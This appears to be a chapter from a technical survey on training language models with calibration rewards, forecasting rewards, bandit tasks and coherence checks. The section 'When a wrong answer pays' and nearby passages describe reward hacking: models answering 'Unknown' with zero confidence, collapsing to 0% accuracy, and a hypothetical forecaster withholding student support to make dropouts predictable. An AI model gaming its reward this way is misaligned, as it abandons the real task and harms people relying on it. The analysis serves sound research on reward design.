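Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence q that the answer is right. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

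R = c − (q − c)²

This is twice the average ticket profit derived above, for tickets that pay out if the model's own answer is right. When q equals the true chance p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting the chance that it is right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

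| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

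On unfamiliar questions, the correctness reward made calibration worse than before training, whereas RLCR halved the calibration error. Results were similar after training on 15,000 mathematics problems, with a calibration error on other subjects of 0.49 for the correctness reward and 0.25 for RLCR.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not the instruction to discuss uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained on correctness reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the discussion.

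An average gap of 21 points on new subjects is large for anyone making decisions. With the student's threshold of 9.1%, an error of that size could easily put a probability on the wrong side. An average can also make a badly trained model look better calibrated than it is. The correctness-trained model gave 85% to 100% confidence almost everywhere, and it looked well calibrated on one common-sense test because the models happened to get about 90% of the questions right.

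RLCR also made probabilities somewhat more coherent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA and exceeded 1 on other subjects, though by less than after correctness training.

Many decisions need more than a single confidence figure. A doctor choosing a test, for example, also needs to know how likely the second and third diagnoses are. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to a list of answers with a confidence for each. When only one answer could be right, the confidences had to sum to at most 1, so the format enforced one part of coherence. On a medical dataset, the lists covered more of the plausible diagnoses than repeated sampling from a model trained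 to give one answer. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

### Confidence as a wager

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes confidence as the size of a bet. A model that states confidence q receives a reward of log q if its answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the expected reward is highest.

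The comparison with betting is exact for a bettor with logarithmic utility, like the one in the Metaculus experiment. This bettor can divide all their money between tickets on "right" at price m and tickets on "wrong" at price 1 − m, putting a fraction q on "right" and 1 − q on "wrong". Their money is then multiplied by q/m if the answer is right and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it is wrong. The logarithm of that factor is the reward minus a term that depends only on the price, so the same q is both the best confidence to state and the best fraction to bet on "right".

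In the experiment, Llama 3 8B answered each trivia question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 10. Training changed only how it rated its confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and accuracy stayed at 63%. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model had higher confidence in the right one about 86% of the time, up from 59%.

The improvement carried over unevenly. Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but didn't improve on common-sense questions (0.28 before and 0.29 after), although the model became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones there.

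The model in this experiment only writes a number, which the reward formula converts into a bet. It never sees a price or chooses a stake, so the results are evidence about its stated beliefs and don't show how it would act if offered real odds.

### When a wrong answer pays

Holding the answer fixed while training the confidence stops the model from choosing a wrong answer to make its confidence easier to get right. If one reward trains both, the model can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score for its confidence. Whether this gets a higher reward than the model's best attempt depends on how the reward is defined. The table shows the average reward for a best attempt that has probability p of being right, stated with honest confidence.

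| Reward | Best attempt earns | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score alone | −p(1 − p) | −0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | −0.31 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | p(2p − 1) | −0.12 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | p² | 0.09 |

A deliberate error with confidence 0 earns 0 under all of these rewards. At p = 0.3, that is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt under all of them except RLCR. An honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when p is above 0.5 with the doubled Brier penalty, and only above about 0.65 with the log score. Tan and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to err deliberately if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence. RLCR only just meets this condition, because both answers earn 0 at confidence 0.

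Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 3B with these rewards. On their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the accuracy figures followed the theory.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

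With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where it gains the most reward by giving up. Models gamed the reward by replying "Unknown" with confidence 0. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero under both of the flawed combined rewards. A bad incentive doesn't always have this effect. On the ordinary version of HotpotQA, accuracy barely changed under either flawed reward, and Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained a model on HotpotQA with the log score.

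When Damani and colleagues used the Brier score alone to train the whole response, the model ended with 0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.00. Perfect calibration is therefore weak evidence of a good model unless someone has also checked that the model still attempts to answer.

The loophole exists in quizzes because the model's choice of answer changes its chance of being right. The first row of the table applies equally to any forecaster that can influence the event it forecasts. An honest forecaster's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. Suppose a model forecast which students would drop out, also decided who got support, and received a Brier reward for its forecasts. It could raise its reward by withholding support from a struggling student, because that would make the dropout easier to predict. The student would be worse off even though the model's belief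 and action agreed.

### Training on questions about the future

Forecasting questions are closer to real decisions than quizzes are, since nobody knows the answer when the model responds, but they are also harder to learn from. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single outcome gives little evidence about the right probability, and that a model can get much of the reward on yes-or-no questions without sound reasoning. It also warns that long training on known outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

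The training algorithm can cause the same drift even if the reward is proper. Most of the work described here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version divides each response's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Damani and colleagues omitted this division, as did the forecasting study below.

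A short calculation shows what the division would do to forecasts of an event. Suppose the sampled forecasts all lie close to q. If the event happened, the reward for a slightly higher forecast rises at the rate 2(1 − q), and if it didn't, the reward falls at the rate 2q. Averaged over many similar events, the push on q is

p × 2(1 − q) − (1 − p) × 2q = 2(p − q)

which stops when q reaches p. But the spread of scores in a group is proportional to the same 2(1 − q) or 2q. Dividing by it cancels those factors and leaves a push proportional to

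p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

For an event with a 60% chance, this is positive whatever q is, so training pushes the forecast all the way towards 100%.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 52,000 questions from news articles. A typical question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. The model, Qwen3-8B, read up to five extracts from older news, then gave an answer and a probability. The researchers added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and scored those with the ordinary Brier score.

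On the open-ended questions, rewarding correctness alone produced confidence estimates so poor that always reporting zero would have scored better. The RLCR reward worked better, but about 40% of the time the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. Adding a second point for correct answers cut this to about 4% and gave the best results of the three rewards.

This is consistent with the proof that RLCR rewards honest effort, because the proof identifies the best policy but doesn't show how strongly training pushes the model towards it. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, trying earns 0.0025 on average under RLCR, barely more than the 0 for giving up. With the extra point, trying earns 0.0525 on average.

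On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. Its calibration also improved on tests of facts and reasoning unrelated to forecasting.

The model improved unevenly across kinds of forecasting question. In a separate comparison, training on open-ended questions alone raised the score on open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions alone raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model needed practice on both kinds, although both call for the probability of a future event.

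Two systems from October 2026 train agents that forecast over many steps. One of them, *AlphaBet* (2026), rewards an agent with the negative Brier score for forecasts of the same event on successive dates. A smaller part of the reward checks the format, including whether the forecast matches the notebook where the agent keeps its working. The notebook check rewards the agent for stating the same belief in both places, but doesn't test whether its decisions fit that belief.

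*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model to search for evidence, asks it to write an updated probability with every search, and rewards the final forecast with 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is the outcome. The model does not see market prices during training, which avoids a problem in the Metaculus betting experiment, where the displayed price was itself evidence. Each search is a decision, but it affects the reward only through the final forecast, so a useful search raises the reward whether or not the probability written with it influenced the choice to search.

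### Fewer contradictions without a reward for consistency

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the model's probabilities for related events were consistent with each other. They used ten checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which include an arbitrage measure of how much guaranteed profit someone could make from the contradictions. The training reward had no term for consistency.

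| Check | Arbitrage score before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" against A and B separately | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| An event against its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| An event against its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The overall reduction was 15%, or 4% on a second measure that allows for noise in the forecasts. The main text of the paper gives 44% and 19%, but its detailed results don't support those figures. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that training can improve coherence without aiming at it. The overall reduction supports that claim, but it is small, and results got worse on the most basic check, which is whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%.

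Both results make sense if training brings each forecast closer to the truth separately. True probabilities are coherent, so forecasts with no error would be coherent too. Short of that, the contradiction between an event and its negation is the sum of the two errors:

q(A) + q(not A) − 1 = (error in A) + (error in not A)

Training can make a model's forecasts more accurate but less coherent. Suppose its forecast for A is 10 points too high and its forecast for not-A is 10 points too low, so the two add up to 100%. If training changes the errors to 6 points too high for A and 5 points too high for not-A, both forecasts are more accurate, but they now add up to 111%.

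Lee and colleagues propose adding a direct reward for consistency where outcomes alone provide too little training signal. But making forecasts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* adjusted forecasts to satisfy a chosen check and found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other checks.

### From a better forecast to a better choice

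The threshold derivation shows that better probabilities lead, on average, to better decisions by a person or program that acts on the model's forecasts, but it doesn't show that the model's own decisions improve. It also puts a value on the improvement. Lee and colleagues report that Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, to improve a 14-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.214 to about 0.197. Averaged over all thresholds, this saves half the difference, or about 0.0085 per decision, in units where the two costs add up to 1. At any single threshold the gain could be zero. For example, correcting a student's probability from 12% to 20% doesn't change the decision when the threshold is 9.1%, because both probabilities are above it.

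These experiments provide little evidence about whether the model itself chooses better. Damani, Bani-Harouni, Tan and Chandak and their colleagues all measured answers and stated probabilities. They do not report giving a trained model explicit costs or odds and asking it to choose. Where a probability did lead to an action, a rule outside the model determined that action. Damani and colleagues used stated confidence to weight votes among sampled answers. In the Polymarket work, simulated trades were based on differences between the forecast and the market price, so the profits show that the forecasts were useful, not that the model would have placed those trades. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists real-money use of Chandak and colleagues' model as untested.

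Even a study that trained both forecasts and bets, and found that they agreed, would leave a question open. Let q be the probability a model states and s the price at which it switches from buying to declining. A scoring rule pulls q towards the truth p, and bets at varied prices pull s towards p as well. If both get close, they must be close to each other:

|q − s| ≤ |q − p| + |s − p|

Forecasts and bets agree because both track the outcome, even if neither depends on the other. They can disagree on unfamiliar cases, where both may be wrong. For a student from a type of course missing from the training data, the model might state 20% but buy tickets only when they are priced below 6%. Since the university's threshold for offering support is 9.1%, the model would then withhold support that its stated belief calls for.

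If a model's choices really depended on its stated beliefs, a wrong belief would lead to a bad decision that was still consistent with that belief, as when the model gave the student a 4% chance of leaving and held back. Poor forecasts therefore help distinguish such a model from one whose choices don't depend on its stated beliefs. The test that Yamin and colleagues applied to medical decisions would also help. If reports and bets come from two separately trained estimates, each with its own errors, the bets will usually contain information about the outcome that the reports lack.

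The limited evidence suggests that forecast training alone won't produce this dependence in a model that lacks it. Among the few models that Pal and colleagues tested, those with better calibration were not reliably more consistent. Chandak and colleagues' model did not transfer its skill from one form of forecasting question to another unless it practiced both, and a bet differs more from a forecasting question than a reworded question does.

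Training on forecasts is more promising for models that already act on their stated estimates, such as those that lost money on programming contracts mainly because they were overconfident. Better calibration should help these models directly, as long as they still act on their estimates after training. The experiments above could test this by also offering the model the same contracts or bets before and after it learns to forecast.

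## Rewarding decisions made over many steps

Developers can let a model make a series of choices and reward it for the results instead of scoring its forecasts, so they don't have to ask it for probabilities. But an early choice can also produce information that improves later ones, so it is harder to tell which action follows from a belief than it is with a single decision.

Suppose one option always pays 0.5. A second option pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it pays 1. For a single choice, the first option is better, with 0.5 against an average of 0.4. With T choices, the agent can try the second option once and keep it only if it pays:

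trying the second option first: 0.4 × T + 0.6 × 0.5 × (T − 1) = 0.7T − 0.3

always taking the first option: 0.5T

Trying the second option is better when there are at least two choices to make. The belief is 40% however many choices remain, but the right first action depends on that number.

### Buttons with unknown payoffs

Researchers call the standard version of this problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, without knowing their average rewards. Choosing an arm to learn about it is called exploration, while choosing the arm that has done best so far is called greedy. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. If the best arm has an average reward of μ* and the agent chooses one with an average of μ, that step adds μ* − μ to the regret.

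The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, balances the two motives by giving each arm a score and choosing the highest:

score = average payoff so far + C × √(log t / N)

Here t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has chosen that arm, and C controls how strongly the rule favours exploration. An untried arm has an infinite score, so the agent tries every arm once before repeating any.

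Suppose C is 1, and an agent has pressed a red button eight times with an average reward of 1.0 and a blue button twice with an average reward of 0.6. Red scores 1.0 + √(2.30/8) = 1.54 and blue scores 0.6 + √(2.30/2) = 1.67, so the agent presses blue next. If that press gives a reward of 0.6, blue's score drops to 1.49, red's rises to 1.55, and the agent goes back to red. If the averages are accurate, the three blue presses have added 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the regret.

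### A correct calculation and a greedy choice

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons and listed the earlier presses and their payoffs. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote a short chain of thought and named a button.

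Before any training on the task, the models stopped exploring too early. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models tried 65%. The models tried few new buttons after the tenth step. The 2B model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the history, even if that button had given low rewards.

To test whether the problem was a lack of knowledge, the researchers told the 27B model to write down the UCB rule, compute every button's score and act on the scores. They counted the calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest score. The table gives shares of all the model's actions.

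| | Pressed the top-scoring button | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation correct | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Calculation wrong | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

In the best-known measurement of the knowing-doing gap, the paper's text gives the share of correct calculations as 87%, although the first row adds up to 90%. The 58% is a share of all cases, but the text describes it as a share of the cases with correct calculations. Dividing by the row total shows that the model made the greedy choice in 64% of those cases and the right choice in only 24%.

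The greedy button differs from the top-scoring one only while some button is untried, because untried buttons have infinite scores. The gap in this experiment therefore comes mostly from the model not pressing new buttons when the rule requires it. Stronger prompts, including hints that infinite scores always win, made little difference.

In the published sample reply, the model gives the untried buttons infinite scores, then writes that green has the highest score and presses green. Its action matches its written conclusion, but that conclusion does not follow from the scores. At least in this reply, then, the model did not work out the right action and then take another.

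It is also unclear whether the model acted against its own beliefs, because it was told to use UCB. A model can compute UCB scores and still expect a familiar button to give more reward over the rest of a short game. With twenty buttons, the untrained 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB after 50 steps. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being too short for UCB to benefit from its exploration.

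### Training on the payoffs

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the 2B and 9B models. In each round, the model played 16 bandits from a pool of 512, for 50 steps each. The reward was the button's rescaled payoff, with a penalty of 5 for a reply that named no valid button. Each reply received credit for the payoffs from that step to the end of the game, so a press that uncovered a good button could also earn credit for later presses. The credit applied to the reasoning and action together. A second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

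After 30,000 updates, the 2B model had lower regret on bandits it had not trained on. With ten buttons, the share it tried at least once rose by 12 percentage points. When the history contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that button often when the history contained many. The results for the 9B model conflict. The researchers report lower regret after training in the main text, but note in the appendix that the untrained model did better in the main comparison. They suggest that the trained model may have explored more than was useful in a 50-step game.

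Rewarding exploration directly had a larger effect. A bonus of 1 for trying a new button raised the share of buttons the 2B model tried from about 50% to 70% and lowered its regret further. Making the models try every button at the start also helped a lot, even without training, which suggests that they could use the payoffs once they had seen them.

The 2B model also improved at tic-tac-toe, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its average return against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0, so the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. The prompt included a list of legal moves, and without it the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random player.

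Models trained to imitate UCB came closer to its performance than models trained on rewards. The researchers recorded 32,000 games played by UCB and used supervised fine-tuning on its choices, either alone or with the score calculations written out. Both versions ended with about the same regret as UCB. The version trained on choices alone shows that a model can learn to choose well without stating any estimate of the buttons' rewards.

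### Whether the gap narrowed

Schmied and colleagues claim in both the first version (April 2025) and the published version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, the published version contains no measurement of the gap after training, even in the appendix. The researchers measured it only in the untrained 27B model, because the two smaller models struggled to compute the scores. They tried a training method that needs fewer computing resources on the 27B model, but it did not improve decisions enough.

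The rise in coverage is indirect evidence. A model that tries more new buttons would probably do better on the test given to the 27B model, which mostly penalises leaving buttons untried. But the 2B model struggles to compute UCB scores, so it is unlikely to be exploring more because it acts on them. It may have learned only that pressing new buttons earns reward.

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains small agents that search scientific papers to answer questions, aiming to narrow the gap between their reasoning and their actions. For example, an agent may work out that the answer is probably in another section, yet keep repeating the same search. The method has the agent write a plan before it acts. After supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's examples, reinforcement learning rewards both the plan and the final answer. The 3B and 7B versions improved by an average of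 5.5% and 3.2% on a score that combines accuracy with the number of turns taken, without losing accuracy. Agents would waste fewer turns if they acted on their reasoning more often, but also if they made better plans, and we can't tell from this score which happened.

### Longer games and unfamiliar tasks

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 50-step five-armed bandits and tested it on 300-step games. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning on UCB's worked calculations with reinforcement learning under three different rewards: the payoff, the chosen arm's true average on a scale from 0 to 1, and a point for choosing the same arm as UCB. An agent "gave up" on the best arm if it never chose that arm after step 150.

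| Agent | Chose the best arm | Gave up on the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, payoff | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, true average | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on UCB | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Always greedy after the first tries | 71.7% | 25.0% |

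The gains carried over to games six times as long and to games with ten arms. They carried over less consistently between games with continuous payoffs and games with payoffs of 0 or 1, especially for agents trained on payoffs or true averages. They did not hold when extra noise made the best arm harder to identify.

The trained agents chose better on average, but they sometimes permanently abandoned the best arm, which the untrained model never did. With 64 games per agent, 9.4% is only six games, so small differences between the trained agents mean little.

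The agent rewarded for matching UCB usually justified its choices with an altered formula, whose exploration term, C × √(log(N + 1)/N), left out the total number of steps, t. With C = 1, the correct term for an arm tried twice grows from 1.22 at step 20 to 1.69 at step 300, so UCB eventually tries that arm again. The altered term stays at 0.74. The reward did little to correct this, because late in a game UCB nearly always chooses the arm with the best average, so a greedy agent can match it without copying its exploration.

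The models' different starting points may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that training made Gemma explore more. The 2B Gemma model hardly explored before training, whereas Qwen2.5 7B made the greedy choice at only 49% of the first 50 steps. Training may have moved both models towards the amount of exploration that works well in a short game, with Gemma exploring more and Qwen less.

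Chen and colleagues also found a clear knowing-doing gap in a trained model, this time after supervised fine-tuning. They trained an agent on payoffs of 0 or 1, then gave it bandits with negative payoffs. It made arithmetic errors and then disregarded its own results. In one set of games, it passed over the arm it had scored highest 78% of the time. Lowering every arm's average payoff by 1 raised this to 89%, and raising the averages by 1 cut it to 44%. The same agent had followed UCB closely on familiar payoffs. The agent that had learned to match UCB through reinforcement learning coped better with the change, as measured by regret, but that comparison didn't test whether its choices followed its calculations.

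*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked for transfer between less similar tasks. Llama 3.1 8B attempted ten kinds of task, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, customer service and a bandit in which it had 20 presses to identify the best arm. The researchers trained it to imitate its successful attempts and then to prefer them to weaker ones. This was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because they used a fixed collection of attempts.

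Training on the other nine kinds of task raised success on the bandit from 42.25% to 62.25%. Leaving other tasks out of training in turn usually gave gains on the omitted task too, although the gain on the code-breaking game Mastermind was minimal. This is good evidence that skill at gathering information can transfer. It is weaker evidence that beliefs and actions cohere, because the success rate doesn't show whether a model chose more informative presses or interpreted the results better.

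### Ordering tests for a patient

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, made a stated belief part of each decision, whereas a bandit agent need not state one. They used Qwen2.5 7B in two roles. In the first, the model reads what doctors know so far about a patient with abdominal pain, names the most likely of four diseases and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. In the second, it reads the record, the suggested diagnosis and the confidence rating, then either orders a test or makes a final diagnosis. After each test result, the model goes through both roles again.

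Training rotates among three objectives. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give the correct diagnosis, and reinforcement learning with the wager reward from *Rewarding Doubt* trains its confidence. Reinforcement learning also trains its choice of tests, with a reward for a correct final diagnosis, a penalty for a wrong one and a penalty for each test.

The researchers used records of 2,400 patients and kept a tenth of them for the final evaluation. Training raised average accuracy across the four diseases from 64.5% to 81.3%, while the cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. The calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.069 to 0.037. A model that received every available result reached 92.8% accuracy, at a cost of $3,793 per patient.

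How confident should such an agent be before it stops testing? Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. An agent with a probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average by diagnosing immediately. If a test costs c and would raise that probability to q′ on average, ordering it first earns 2q′ − 1 − c. The test is worthwhile when

2(q′ − q) > c

The researchers set the charges for all the tests to add up to the reward for a correct diagnosis, so a CT scan is charged at 0.13. Under the assumed penalty, a scan is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than about 7 percentage points. An agent that is only 60% sure of its diagnosis should therefore stop if no remaining test would help, and one that is 90% sure should continue if a test with a low charge would settle the diagnosis.

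Bani-Harouni and colleagues do not report whether the agent's choices followed its confidence in this way. In a version without test charges, removing the first role reduced average accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%, but this removed both the suggested diagnosis and the confidence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. A more direct test would be to change only the confidence, from 9 to 3, and see whether the agent orders more tests.

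The prompt lists the tests without their prices, so the prices are not supplied utilities. When the researchers retrained the model with an extremely high price for a routine blood count, the share of patients for whom it ordered the count fell from 19.2% to 2.5%. Training had built the prices into the model's behavior, but nothing in this procedure teaches the model to adjust if a hospital states different prices in the prompt.

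### What a higher reward leaves open

Let K mean that a model's calculation is correct. Its chance of choosing the right action is then

Pr(right) = Pr(K) × Pr(right | K) + Pr(not K) × Pr(right | not K)

For the 27B Gemma model, this total is 0.90 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.22. A task reward depends only on the total. If training raised it to 0.60, the model might have begun to act on its scores, or it might have learned to press untried buttons regardless of them. Both changes raise Pr(right | K), so even a direct measurement of the knowing-doing gap could improve without the calculation influencing the choice any more than before.

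Wrong calculations would help distinguish a model that acts on its scores from one with a good habit, because the first will press the wrong button and the second will often press the right one anyway. The untrained 27B model pressed the right button more often after a correct calculation, which hints that the calculation had some influence, although the correct calculations may have come from easier situations.

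Rewarding the whole reply also gives reasoning and action the same credit. If a model computes the right scores and then chooses badly, training makes both less likely. A lucky choice can reinforce a faulty calculation. Chen and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind in the agent that altered the UCB formula. Early in training, the agent used the correct formula but made arithmetic mistakes, and it later settled on the altered one.

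Higher rewards in these experiments are therefore evidence of better decisions, but the experiments largely didn't measure whether the model's actions matched its beliefs. None of the bandit studies separately collected the model's estimates of each button's reward before it chose. Even with those estimates, a researcher would have to allow for the value of exploration, since pressing a button that seems worse can be the right choice.

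*STOCKTAKE* (2026) offers a way to separate the two kinds of error in longer tasks. Its agents must infer hidden problems, such as a failing supplier, from noisy signs, and it compares them with an ideal reasoner that has the same information. It measures how long an agent takes to detect a problem separately from how often the agent acts on what it has detected. Comparing these measures before and after reinforcement learning could show whether training had improved the agent's beliefs or its use of them, at least as far as its written reasoning reveals them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies the same question for beliefs held inside the model, using agents in a grid world.

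## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A scoring rule can reward a forecast only once the outcome is known, which may take years for a student's degree. Finding a contradiction between forecasts doesn't require the outcome. If a model gives a student a 60% chance of leaving university and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of staying, at least one answer is wrong whatever the student does. A developer could write thousands of related questions and reward the model when its answers are consistent.

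Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form for such rewards. A model gives answers y₁ and y₂ to two related prompts x₁ and x₂, and a function φ scores how well the answers fit together. Training raises the average of

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

over answers sampled from the model. The usual kinds of fine-tuning score each answer separately, so they never directly penalise a contradiction between two conversations. The function φ can compare two probabilities, several purchases, or a model's description of its behaviour with the behaviour itself.

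### The largest guaranteed profit

One way to measure disagreement between probabilities is by how much money a bettor could make from it. Each stated probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and the bettor can buy or sell at those prices. In the example, the two prices add up to 1.10. The bettor sells half a ticket on each event and collects 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. The student either leaves or stays, so the bettor pays out 0.5 in either case and keeps 0.05, which is the model's loss per unit staked.

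In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the theorem behind this test, that probabilities are coherent if and only if they are safe from every Dutch book. One half is easy to prove. If a single distribution could produce all the probabilities, the price of every ticket equals its average payout, so any combination of bets has an average profit of zero and can't make money in every outcome. The other half is that a bettor can exploit any set of probabilities that fits no distribution. Andrews emphasises that a set of answers that passes this test will pass any other test of coherence on the same answers.

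To find the best Dutch book, let q_i be the stated probability of event i and b_i the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let 1_i(ω) equal 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the b_i to maximise the worst-case profit:

maximise, over b, the smallest value across outcomes ω of Σ b_i × (1_i(ω) − q_i)

subject to Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

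This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly once someone has listed the possible outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar show that the solution also equals the smallest distance the answers must move to become coherent, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. Lowering 60% and 50% by 5 points each gives 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%, and those 5 points match the profit of 0.05.

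A developer could subtract this profit from a model's reward. But the profit doesn't show which answer was wrong. Changing the answers to either 60% and 40% or 50% and 50% removes the contradiction, whatever the student's real chance of leaving.

### How much current forecasts contradict one another

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar measured this profit using questions about the stock market. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall within a given range. Four ranges and their combinations made 14 events, and the researchers asked about each in a separate conversation. One model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of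 a ticket on the combined one is certain to gain 0.011.

Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Those profits would correspond to probabilities for an event and its negation that add up to about 100.4% and 140%. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more coherent than newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so coherence on this task did not simply follow general capability.

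Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Its contradictions increased when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. They increased most when the person expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Anchoring would explain the last result. If the model started with 20% for an event and 80% for its negation, then moved each answer a fifth of the way towards 70%, its answers would become 30% and 78%. These add up to 108% and give a bettor a profit of 0.04.

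The model gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so random noise doesn't explain the contradictions either. But when the researchers asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero, which shows that the model could give consistent answers when it had to produce them together. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to reason through related events before answering about one of them, perhaps with the linear program as the reward, but they did not train a model this way.

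Contradictions can be much larger in other tasks. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. Going by its first-token probabilities, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 cases. A program that acted on these answers would reject whichever it asked about, the label or its negation. The probabilities that the label did and did not apply should sum to 100%, but the sum was off by an average of 29 points when they were read from the tokens and 12 when the model stated them. Someone betting against the model could exploit these gaps for guaranteed profits of about 0.15 and 0.06, respectively.

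### One belief behind every purchase

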